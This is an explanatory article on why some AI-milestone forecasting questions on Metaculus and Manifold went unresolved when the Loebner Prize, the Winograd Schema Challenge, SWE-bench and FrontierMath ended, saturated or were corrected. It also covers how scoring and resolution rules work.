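# AI milestone questions that cannot be resolved because their test or institution has gone

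## How a forecasting question about AI is settled

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect predictions about future events and later score them against what happened. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a regular subject, and a typical AI question concerns when a milestone will be reached, such as a machine first passing a Turing test, in which a judge chats with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Scoring these predictions requires an agreed definition of the milestone, and question writers have often based theirs on a chatbot contest, a published set of test problems, or a leaderboard that some organisation maintains. A contest can lose its organisers, or researchers can drop a set of problems that have become too easy for current systems, decades before the question is due to close.

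### The platforms and the parts of a question

Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started, asks its users for probabilities directly. A user might set a slider at 70%, and can move it whenever news comes in. According to its FAQ, the site publishes a median of all users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the Community Prediction. Users stake nothing and earn scores, which were called Metaculus points until late 2023. Some tournaments also award cash. Human entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

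Manifold is a prediction market where users bet against each other in mana, a play currency they cannot turn into cash. Real-money exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket work the same way with dollars. In an example from The Paypers' *What are prediction markets and how do they work on blockchain infrastructure?*, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 65 cents implies a probability of roughly 65%. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi, while Polymarket's largest exchange is offshore and claims to block American users, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets*.

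A forecasting question has a text, usually one sentence long, and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that decide the outcome. Most criteria also name a resolution source, which is the dataset, contest or organisation whose output settles the question. In the call for entries *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026), "Will 2027 be especially hot?" is a poor question because people can argue about "especially". It would be better to ask whether NASA's GISTEMP temperature record will rank 2027 as the warmest year. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. Its question pages also have a background section, which affects the outcome only in rare or old cases.

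Forecasting starts on a question's open date and stops on its closing date, and the resolution date is when the site expects to have the answer. These dates matter for a question about next month's unemployment figure, but they can be little more than placeholders for an open-ended AI question. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set both its closing date and its resolution date at 1 January 2200. The question ends when some system meets the criteria, so any outside test in those criteria would have to remain available, or at least leave a usable record, for up to 180 years.

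Only Metaculus's own administrators can resolve a public question there. On Manifold the person who created the market normally does it.

### Scoring, and why it needs an outcome

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

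The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the event 80% gets ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if it happens and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it does not. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. The log score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

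Metaculus now uses two scores, both based on the log score. The Baseline score rescales it so that a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. On this scale, the 80% forecast earns +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100.

Brier and log are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose a site awarded forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and the question was whether a fair die would land on six. An honest forecast of 17% would average 0.72 points, while a dishonest forecast of 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast would do better, averaging −0.45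 against −0.54.

Both formulas require the outcome, so an unresolved question cannot be scored. It adds nothing to a forecaster's record, whether they gave 95% or 5%, and nobody who relied on the site's probability can find out whether it was accurate.

Even a clear outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill by itself. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that a forecast is a probability but each question has only one outcome, so telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. If the true probability is always 70% and the questions are independent, the better forecaster's average lead reaches twice its standard error after about 350 questions, under either scoring rule. Studies of whole platforms use far more. A paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*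 drew on about one million resolved questions and contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*. Questions about the arrival of general AI are few by comparison and may take decades to resolve, so losing one matters more than losing one of several hundred questions about monthly statistics.

Questions are fairly often lost this way. Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, for all causes. They also had an expert check 100 questions that their software had written, and three had to be discarded because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted one data series, and the permitted sources for the other two questions did not publish the required figures. These questions had run for about three months at most.

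### The possible endings

A yes-or-no question normally resolves as Yes or No. A question about a quantity resolves as a number, and a "when" question resolves as a date. Metaculus resolved a question about US jobless claims as 395 thousand and one about the next international health emergency as 23 July 2022. If the answer lies beyond the question's range, the question can resolve as "more than" or "later than" the limit, as a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster did.

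Forecasting platforms can also void a question, which leaves everyone without a score. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts needed to settle it are unclear or unavailable, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them, often because it relied on an assumption that proved false. Manifold labels a voided question N/A.

Metaculus draws a fine distinction between Ambiguous and Annulled when a question has a problem with its data source. Under its FAQ, a source that is no longer available is a ground for Ambiguous, while a change in the source's methodology counts as an overturned assumption, which is a ground for Annulled. The labels on older questions do not show this distinction, because Metaculus introduced Annulled only in April 2023 and used Ambiguous for every void question before then.

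Manifold also lets creators resolve a market to a probability. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user's guide on the site, recommends this for events that only partly happened. The creator can declare that the facts amount to "75% YES" and settle the market at that figure. The guide accepts N/A if the criteria allowed for it from the start, as with an election bet that lapses if a candidate dies.

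### Three ways of tying a question to a test

When the milestone is a test, the author can tie the question to a named event, a type of test, or a score on a fixed dataset. The choice matters a lot if the test later disappears.

A named-event question is about whether a particular organisation will do a particular thing, such as award a medal. One example is Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). The Loebner Prize was a contest in which chatbots took a Turing test. Metaculus closed the question as Ambiguous about a month after opening it.

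A test-type question is about whether a system will pass a certain type of test, so it needs no particular organiser. An early wording of Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a system that could reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". Anybody could in principle hold such a test. An author can also describe the type of test without referring to a contest. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for Metaculus's companion question on general AI. These criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants may send text, images and audio files.

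A dataset question depends on a score. An example is whether any system will score 90% on Winogrande, a large collection of sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a word refers to. The early question about weakly general AI had a similar condition, but its author allowed a "comparable data set" on which humans score at least 90%. That wording makes the condition closer to a type of test than to one fixed set of problems, and somebody has to judge which data sets are comparable.

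### How a source can fail

A test that is meant to settle a question can fail in at least five ways. Its organisers may end it. It may saturate, meaning the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Its publisher may correct it or replace it with a new version. It may still exist while nobody runs it on new systems. Or its publisher may close, and the leaderboard or answer key may disappear as a result. How much the failure harms the question depends on how the question's author tied it to the test.

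| Failure | Named event | Type of test | Score on a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest or test ends | Severe: the event can no longer happen | Moderate: someone else must stage the test | Slight, if the data stay public |
| It saturates | Slight | Slight, unless organisers lose interest | Severe for "what will the top score be?"; slight for a threshold already passed |
| The publisher corrects or replaces it | Moderate: the same award may come to mean something else | Moderate: which edition defines the type? | Severe: which version counts? |
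| Nobody runs it any more | Severe: same result as an ended contest | Severe: a new test needs judges and money | Moderate: anyone with the data and the system can run it |
| The publisher closes | Severe, if it also gave the award | Moderate: the rules may survive only in archives | Severe, if the answers were secret |

A question can sometimes still be resolved after the contest it depends on has ended. Suppose the question is whether a contest will award its medal by 2030, and the organisers give up in 2027. The literal answer is No, so the platform can score everyone. But forecasters then score well for foreseeing the organisers' difficulties, and the scores don't measure who understood AI. A question about when the medal will be awarded can't be resolved this way, because there will be no award date.

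Saturation need not prevent a threshold question from resolving. If the criteria require 90% and systems reach 95%, the question has resolved, though the result may no longer be impressive. A problem arises when the threshold is higher than the share of official answers that are correct. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly scores 97%, and a system can reach a 98% threshold only by reproducing some of the errors.

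Questions that depend on a test are hardest to resolve when nobody will pay for the test. Testing a system on a dataset takes a computer and access to the system, but a serious Turing test also needs judges and human participants, and a company with a strong chatbot may see no reason to organise one. The rules of the early question about weakly general AI partly address this by accepting a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system could meet the criteria, without a demonstration. This avoids the expense of a test but makes the resolution depend on the developers' credibility.

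When a forecasting question defines a type of test by reference to a contest, resolving it depends on the contest's records. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* relies on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for the prize's format. The archived rules ran only to 2018, and the last contest, in 2019, had a very different format without judges. The essay interprets the criterion as referring to the older format, which is sensible, but the phrase "of the type that would win" does not specify which format applies.

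## Contests that ended before their questions were settled

The Loebner Prize ran every year from 1991 to 2019, and no program ever won its silver medal. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest in which programs had to work out what pronouns refer to, ran once, in 2016. Metaculus users answered forecasting questions about both contests, and at least three of those questions ended without anyone receiving a score.

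### How the Loebner Prize worked

In 1990 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, agreed with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts to pay for a contest based on the Turing test. According to the contest's former website, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, he pledged $100,000 and a solid 18-carat gold medal for the first computer whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

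The Loebner Prize later had three medals. In 2011 the bronze came with $4,000, the silver with $25,000 and the gold with $100,000, according to that year's host (University of Exeter, *Loebner Prize*, 2011). Bronze went to the program the judges ranked as most human-like, so there was a winner every year, however poor the programs were. Silver required a program to pass as a person in text conversation, and gold required it to look and sound human as well. The International Herald Tribune (2001) thought this last condition would keep the gold medal out of reach for some time.

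In the 2010s the finals had four judges, four programs and four human volunteers, known as confederates. In each round a judge typed to one program and one confederate at the same time, then decided which was the computer. The pairings changed each round, so after four rounds each judge had met every program and confederate. In Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, a judge from the 2014 finals described 25-minute rounds with no restrictions on the subject. Alan Turing's prediction, which Shieber quotes, was less demanding. He expected that by 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer after five minutes.

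Accounts differ on what a program had to do to win the Loebner silver medal. BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* give the usual version, that it had to fool at least half the judges. The 2014 judge wrote that it had to fool three judges out of four. Kelion, Spencer and McCague, who covered the 2015 finals live for the BBC, reported that the $100,000 prize was for fooling half the judges and that the conversations lasted five minutes.

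Whether the medal took two judges or three matters a great deal, because four verdicts are a very small sample. Let *q* be the chance that a program fools any one judge, and suppose the four verdicts are independent. The chance that it fools at least two of them is:

1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³

If a program imitates a person perfectly, the judges can only guess, so *q* is 0.5 and the formula gives the program only a 69% chance of winning the silver medal. If the rule was three judges out of four, the chance would be 31%.

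Luck could also help a weak program. With *q* at 0.2, a program has an 18% chance of fooling two judges, and four such finalists would have about a 55% chance of including a silver medallist in a given year. No program ever won silver, so the real finalists were probably much worse. The judges in 2011 identified the computer every time. Ed Keedwell, who ran the 2015 contest, told the BBC that a winner of the $100,000 prize was still "multiple decades" away.

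Even while the contest was running, the answer to any question about when the first silver medal would be awarded depended partly on luck and partly on whether the contest would survive.

### Why the prize ended

Loebner had lost interest years earlier. The Aperiodical (2012), summarising an interview he gave to TechRepublic, reported that he continued "largely out of a sense of obligation" and thought the chatbots' progress had been "glacial". In 2014 the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British learned society, took over the contest. It intended to hold the finals permanently at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker, but the arrangement lasted for five contests.

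Loebner died in December 2016, and the BBC reported that there was no longer any funding for the prize. The contest also got little publicity. The finals took place in two side rooms at Bletchley Park, and according to Steve Worswick, who won repeatedly with his chatbot Mitsuku, the few people who wandered in were museum visitors who preferred to talk about the war. The large technology companies never entered, though in 2013 somebody entered Apple's Siri without the company's involvement, and it came 14th.

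The most direct evidence for why the format changed is a forum post by the organiser, signed "Andrew", titled *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019). He wrote that the prize in its traditional form was "unsustainable". It had come to depend on finding sponsors, and Bletchley Park offered too little public exposure to attract any. He also mentioned entrants' complaints about the technical rules and a wish for something livelier than a regular meeting of the same few people.

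In an informal 2019 post that he called non-binding, Andrew, who was in charge of the competition, said he planned to replace it with an exhibition. Anyone who still wanted a classic Turing test could arrange one there, and the organisers would help to find confederates but would not award medals or prize money. One chatbot developer replied to ask whether this meant that nobody would ever win Loebner's gold medal for passing the test.

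The 2019 Loebner Prize exhibition took place at Swansea University from 12 to 15 September. It had 17 chatbots and more than 300 visitors, and Mitsuku won for the fifth time, according to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019). The BBC reported that the public would judge the chatbots and that there would be no human competitors, although Andrew had expected a panel of judges to award the prizes. Without human competitors, a judge could not mistake a program for the human in the pair, so no program could meet the old condition for a silver medal.

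There was no contest in 2020, and in November of that year the BBC's *Robot Bores* described the competition as "now defunct". AISB does not seem to have announced a closure. In August 2026 its online archive for the prize still contained only the report on the Swansea event, AISB (2019), with no notice that the contest had ended. The evidence that a lack of sponsors ended the traditional format is good, since it comes from the organiser. It is less clear why the exhibition had no successor. The pandemic would have made a public event difficult and may explain 2020, but that is a guess, and it does not explain the later years.

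### Questions about the silver medal

On 24 September 2021, Metaculus opened question 8025, about when the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal. That was two years after the last contest and almost eleven months after the BBC called the prize defunct. A question writer who relied on AISB's website could easily have missed that the prize had ended.

Metaculus recorded forecasts from only five people. Their combined median was July 2031, with a quarter of the probability before late May 2026 and another quarter after June 2037. They put just 0.5% beyond 2100, the end of the range, although anyone who thought the medal would never be awarded should have put most of their probability there. They also gave about a 10% chance to a medal before 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened. In a group of five, one or two careless entries could account for these figures. Taken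 at face value, though, the forecasters were estimating when chatbots would be good enough to win, and assuming that someone would still be there to award the medal.

Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 27 October 2021. Under the site's present definitions, Annulled might fit better, since the facts were clear and the question's author had wrongly assumed that the contest still existed, but Metaculus did not add that label until 2023. The mistake did little harm, as only five people lost a forecast, each about a month old.

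Far more people, 791 in all, made forecasts on question 73, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* Their community prediction was 60%. In December 2024 the question was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution. No available record shows how it ended.

The question's title refers to passing a "silver" test rather than receiving a medal, so the end of the Loebner Prize did not automatically make the question unanswerable. Somebody else could run a test with the same format, although Metaculus would then have to decide whether it was close enough to the original. On the Baseline score that Metaculus now uses, a forecaster who held 60% throughout would receive about +26 for a Yes, −32 for a No, and nothing if the question were voided.

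Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) also depends on the same test. It is about the interval between that event and the development of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. It opened in May 2020, eight months after the last Loebner contest, and is not due to resolve until 2075. Its 41 forecasters estimated 1.3 years. Resolving it will require the dates of both events, and question 73 was meant to help establish the first. A one-year disagreement about when a program passed the silver test would be almost as large as the estimated interval.

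The question about weakly general AI also cites the silver prize, so the end of the contest affected more than the questions with "silver" in their titles.

### Winograd schemas and the 2016 contest

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema consists of two almost identical sentences with the same ambiguous pronoun, and swapping a word or two changes who or what the pronoun refers to. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the example that inspired the name, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd:

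*The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.*

Here "they" are the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is identical in both versions, so a program cannot find the answer by always choosing the nearest noun or the subject of the sentence. It needs to know something about why councils refuse permits. Each question has two possible answers, one of them right, so nobody has to judge whether a program seems human, and a program cannot pass by making jokes or changing the subject.

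The Loebner organisers borrowed the idea in 2018, when they used twenty fixed questions to choose finalists from eleven programs. In one question, somebody went to the toilet during a film "because it was too long", and the programs had to say what was too long. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records several programs answering that it was the toilet. One program, Momo, correctly answered that it was the film and also solved a similar question about a chicken and a fox, but it finished eighth because it did badly on the small talk.

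The Winograd Schema Challenge took place as a contest on 11 July 2016, at a large AI conference in New York. The organisers planned two rounds. The first had 60 pronoun problems from published literature, mostly stories. These were easier to collect than true schemas, which somebody has to invent. Programs that did well enough would have gone on to a second round of Winograd schemas.

None of the four contestants did. The best score was 58%, or 35 correct answers out of 60, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. Two of the others got 48% and the fourth got 32%. Some pronouns had as many as five candidate answers, so a program that guessed at random would have averaged about 45%. The standard error of such a program's score is a little over 6 percentage points, so Liu's score was about two standard errors above guessing. It is fairly weak evidence of any understanding,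 because Liu's team had entered three versions and this was the best result of all the entries.

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once. The organisers awarded no prizes and cancelled the second round, so no program in the contest was tested on a Winograd schema.

### Two questions about contests that did not happen

Five months later, on 14 December 2016, Metaculus opened question 401, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, on whether the next contest would show "significant progress". Collectively, 72 forecasters gave this a 33% chance, but there was no 2018 contest. Davis and colleagues write that the challenge ran once and that the sponsor has since withdrawn, so no prize is available. They don't give the sponsor's reasons or explain why the 2018 contest was dropped.

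Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 13 June 2018. It could arguably have chosen No, because a contest that did not take place had shown no progress. If it had, a forecaster who held 33% throughout would have scored about +42 on the current Baseline scale. One who held 5% because they doubted that the organisers would find the money would have scored about +93, even with no opinion about AI. Resolving the question as Ambiguous avoided rewarding forecasts that had nothing to do with AI, but it also gave no credit to forecasters who had foreseen the cancellation.

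Three days later, Anthony's *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2018) appeared as a replacement, numbered question 644. Its answer would be a number, which is clearer than "significant progress", but the number still had to come from a contest that had just failed to take place. The community prediction from 77 forecasters was 88.7%. The question was due to close in May 2020, and on 31 December 2020 Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous too.

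By then researchers had largely solved the underlying problem. During 2019 several research groups took language models trained on very large amounts of text, trained them further on pronoun problems, and reported accuracy of 90% or more on Winograd schemas. The best program in 2016 had scored 58% on what was supposed to be the easier round. In three years AI had made the kind of progress that the forecasters were trying to predict, and their 88.7% looks like a good forecast of it.

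Counting it as correct would be too generous. The published results were for schemas that anyone could download, including the 150 in the collection by Davis and colleagues, and a model trained on much of the web may have been trained on some of them. A contest would have used new problems and given each team a limited number of entries. The 2016 contest was not an encouraging precedent either, because several American universities that had earlier reported scores above 70% on published schemas did not take part. The 2019 systems might have scored 90% in a real contest, or only 75%.

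This uncertainty is much smaller than that of Metaculus, which was left with no answer at all. Researchers could see by the end of 2019 that the schemas were no longer too hard for AI systems. If the question had been about the best published accuracy on a particular set of schemas by May 2020, the answer would have been a number around the forecasters' estimate. The test problems were still free to download after the contest ended.

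Question 438 shows that a contest question can resolve perfectly well. In Anthony's *How much participation in the "general AI challenge"?* (2017), Metaculus users had to predict the turnout for a competition that was under way that year. The question opened on 15 February 2017 and Metaculus resolved it on 14 September. The 39 forecasters had a community prediction of 114, and the answer was about 13, so they were too high by a factor of nearly nine. (The recorded figure is 13.02. The decimals probably come from the way the site places numbers on a continuous scale, since nobody can submit a fiftieth of an entry.)

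The question about the number of entrants resolved because forecasters had to predict only seven months ahead, while the organisers were still at work, and because counting participants doesn't require any program to succeed. Those features also made it much less informative about AI. Metaculus could score its users' large overestimate of the number of entrants, but not their much better estimate of how well machines would soon read.

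## Benchmarks that saturate, are corrected or are withdrawn

A forecasting question can avoid the difficulties of contests by using a benchmark, which is a set of problems with a scoring rule. Metaculus resolved two questions from the years after the Winograd contest in the usual way.

In 2019, Metaculus asked whether a single language model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by May 2020 (question 2982, *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score*). The 74 forecasters gave this an 85% chance. No model reached that score, so Metaculus resolved the question as No, and the community received a Baseline score of about −126.

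Metaculus question 6184, *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2021), was about SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test. The exact-match rate is the share of test questions on which a program's answer is identical to a reference answer. Forecasters had until March 2021 to predict the best rate on 14 January 2022, and their community prediction was 91.1%. The benchmark was nearly saturated by that January, but the question still resolved, at 90.939%.

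Both questions resolved within about a year of opening. Newer benchmarks have changed faster than that.

### SWE-bench and its replacements

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can resolve real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the report or request and the code as it stood before the project's programmers dealt with it. It then changes the code, and passes if the result satisfies tests it has not seen. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI worked with software engineers to select 500 sounder problems, which it released in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

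Anyone with an open question about "SWE-bench" then had to decide which set it referred to. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, a market about 2024, asked traders whether to switch to Verified. The market resolved NO. It would have resolved YES on Verified, where the best score that December was about 62%, according to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, so the creator must have kept the original set. On that set, Metaculus resolved *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) at 29.38%, close to the community prediction of 30.9%.

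Metaculus switched its question *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had announced three days before the question opened. The title now includes the note "[Edit: Verified version]". The question resolved as 12 June 2025, seven weeks earlier than the median forecast.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI abandoned Verified as well, announcing in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores and recommending that other developers do the same. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description did not specify. For example, one problem could be passed only by a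 program that named a new function "get_annotation". In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes from memory.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set. If the other 418 are sound, a system that solves all of them and none of the faulty ones scores 83.6%. It must also pass at least 32 faulty problems to reach 90%, and at least 57 to reach 95%. It can pass them by guessing what the hidden tests require or by reproducing a memorized official fix.

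Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of a forecasting error. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the year's AI progress in a survey by the publication AI Digest. Their median forecast for the best score on the benchmark was 88%, and the survey recorded a result of 80.9%. The research organisation Epoch AI doubted in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that faulty problems were responsible, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10% and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. But if OpenAI's count is right, a score of 88% required a system to pass at least 22 faulty problems, so whether the forecast came true depended on the quality of the test as well as on AI progress.

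Questions about SWE-bench Verified can still be resolved after OpenAI's withdrawal, because SWE-bench still has a page and a leaderboard for the Verified set and other companies can go on reporting scores. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had a median of September 2025 in its early months, which was too soon. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly reached 93.9% in April 2026, after OpenAI had told everyone to stop using the benchmark. Metaculus could easily date the milestone, though it is doubtful how much the milestone still means. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* gave 2026 an 82% chance.

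A withdrawal does more damage if a question's criteria rely on companies to publish their own scores. The creator of Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* resolved the market to Anthropic using the companies' press releases. A 2026 market with the same wording would effectively exclude OpenAI, however good its models were.

In November 2024, long before the withdrawal, Metaculus annulled one question about the benchmark, *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). The page shows a 49% probability for a question that begins with "when", so its author probably set it up as the wrong type. Only one person had made a forecast.

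OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, claimed that 15 to 24% of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable. In July 2026 OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and retracted its recommendation. AI agents and a researcher had judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a group of software engineers had judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall.

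The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, so the faults can raise a score as well as lower it. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

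A platform that followed OpenAI's advice in February and moved its questions to SWE-bench Pro would have faced the same decision five months later. Manifold listed a market on the top Pro score, but its deadline was 1 January 2026, before both announcements. No question is known to have been voided because of either announcement.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. The hardest group, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, 48 of them private. Some would take a specialist several days to solve.

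Epoch made small corrections before the large one. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading software and the other in the problem's wording. It revised the scores of several models, as it reported in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two problems are worth about four percentage points on a set of 48, so correcting them can move a model over a threshold months after it was tested.

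In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

A threshold on the old set has no exact equivalent on the new one. If a question written in 2025 asked when a system would score 80% on Tier 4, that meant solving 39 of the 48 private problems, and now means solving 33 of 41. The problems have changed as well. In the worst case, where the official answers to all 19 problems that Epoch corrected or removed were wrong, a system that answered every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the original 50 and missed the 80% threshold. The highest possible score was probably above 62%, since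 a system can sometimes produce the expected answer to a badly worded problem.

Epoch still hosts a page for the old version (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), so a platform could require the original problem set. That would work only if Epoch kept testing new models on problems it knows to be wrong.

The correction would be less of a problem for questions about which company leads than for questions about particular scores. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

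Questions that resolved before the June correction keep their results, although those results now look less exact. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same system would probably have scored higher on the corrected problems, so the forecast would have looked slightly too low. Scores also exceeded the answer options on a matching Manifold market, so its creator made another with wider options, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The survey's 40.7% falls in that market's 40–45% range. The correction is not known to have changed the outcome of any question.

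### A new set of problems every quarter

LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from programming competitions and regularly adds new ones, which makes a model less likely to have seen them in training. The "best score on LiveCodeBench Pro" can therefore refer to a different set of problems each quarter.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about the benchmark's hard problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the experts were substantially underestimating progress, and announced that the question would resolve at 33% or more even if later problem sets were harder.

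A reader commented under the article that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the previous top four models had solved one. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%.

Counting the best result from any quarter also makes a lucky high score more likely. A system that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and would have about an 18% chance of doing so at least once over four quarterly sets. The Forecasting Research Institute may still be right that the experts' forecasts were too low, because it had found similar underestimates on three older benchmarks. But a prediction for 2030 that comes true within weeks because of five solved problems is weaker evidence against those forecasts than it appears. The forecasts came from the institute's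 own panel, and the 2026 question has not yet resolved.

### Several official scores for one system

A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the problems to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose a benchmark's publisher tests one model with two harnesses and publishes both results. The model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 95% with a harness that uses features designed by the model's developer.

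If a question asked whether any AI would score 90% according to the publisher, those figures could support either a yes or a no. The standard result is better for comparing companies, because their models are all tested the same way. The higher score is a reasonable choice for a question about whether any AI system can solve the problems at all, because the harness is part of the system.

Smaller differences in testing have affected real benchmarks. A trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* complained that OpenAI reported scores on only 477 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI uses 484, and it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In November 2025, Epoch also raised the limit on how much text a model could process per FrontierMath problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it. It reran only some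 recent models, so the older scores were not strictly comparable with the new ones.

The AI Digest survey also had to use imperfect measurements. One of its questions was about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. The best available result at the end of 2025 was 1.13, very close to the median forecast of 1.1, but it covered only five of the tasks. If the same model had averaged 0.68 on the other two, its overall score would have been 1.0. Metaculus's version of the question specified the "original 7" tasks, so on a strict reading the five-task result does not answer it.

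The survey's figure for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the change doubled the forecast error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

### When a model outgrows the measurement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their "time horizon". It gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and knows roughly how long each takes a human expert. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve reaches 50%. If a model's horizon is two hours, METR estimates that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

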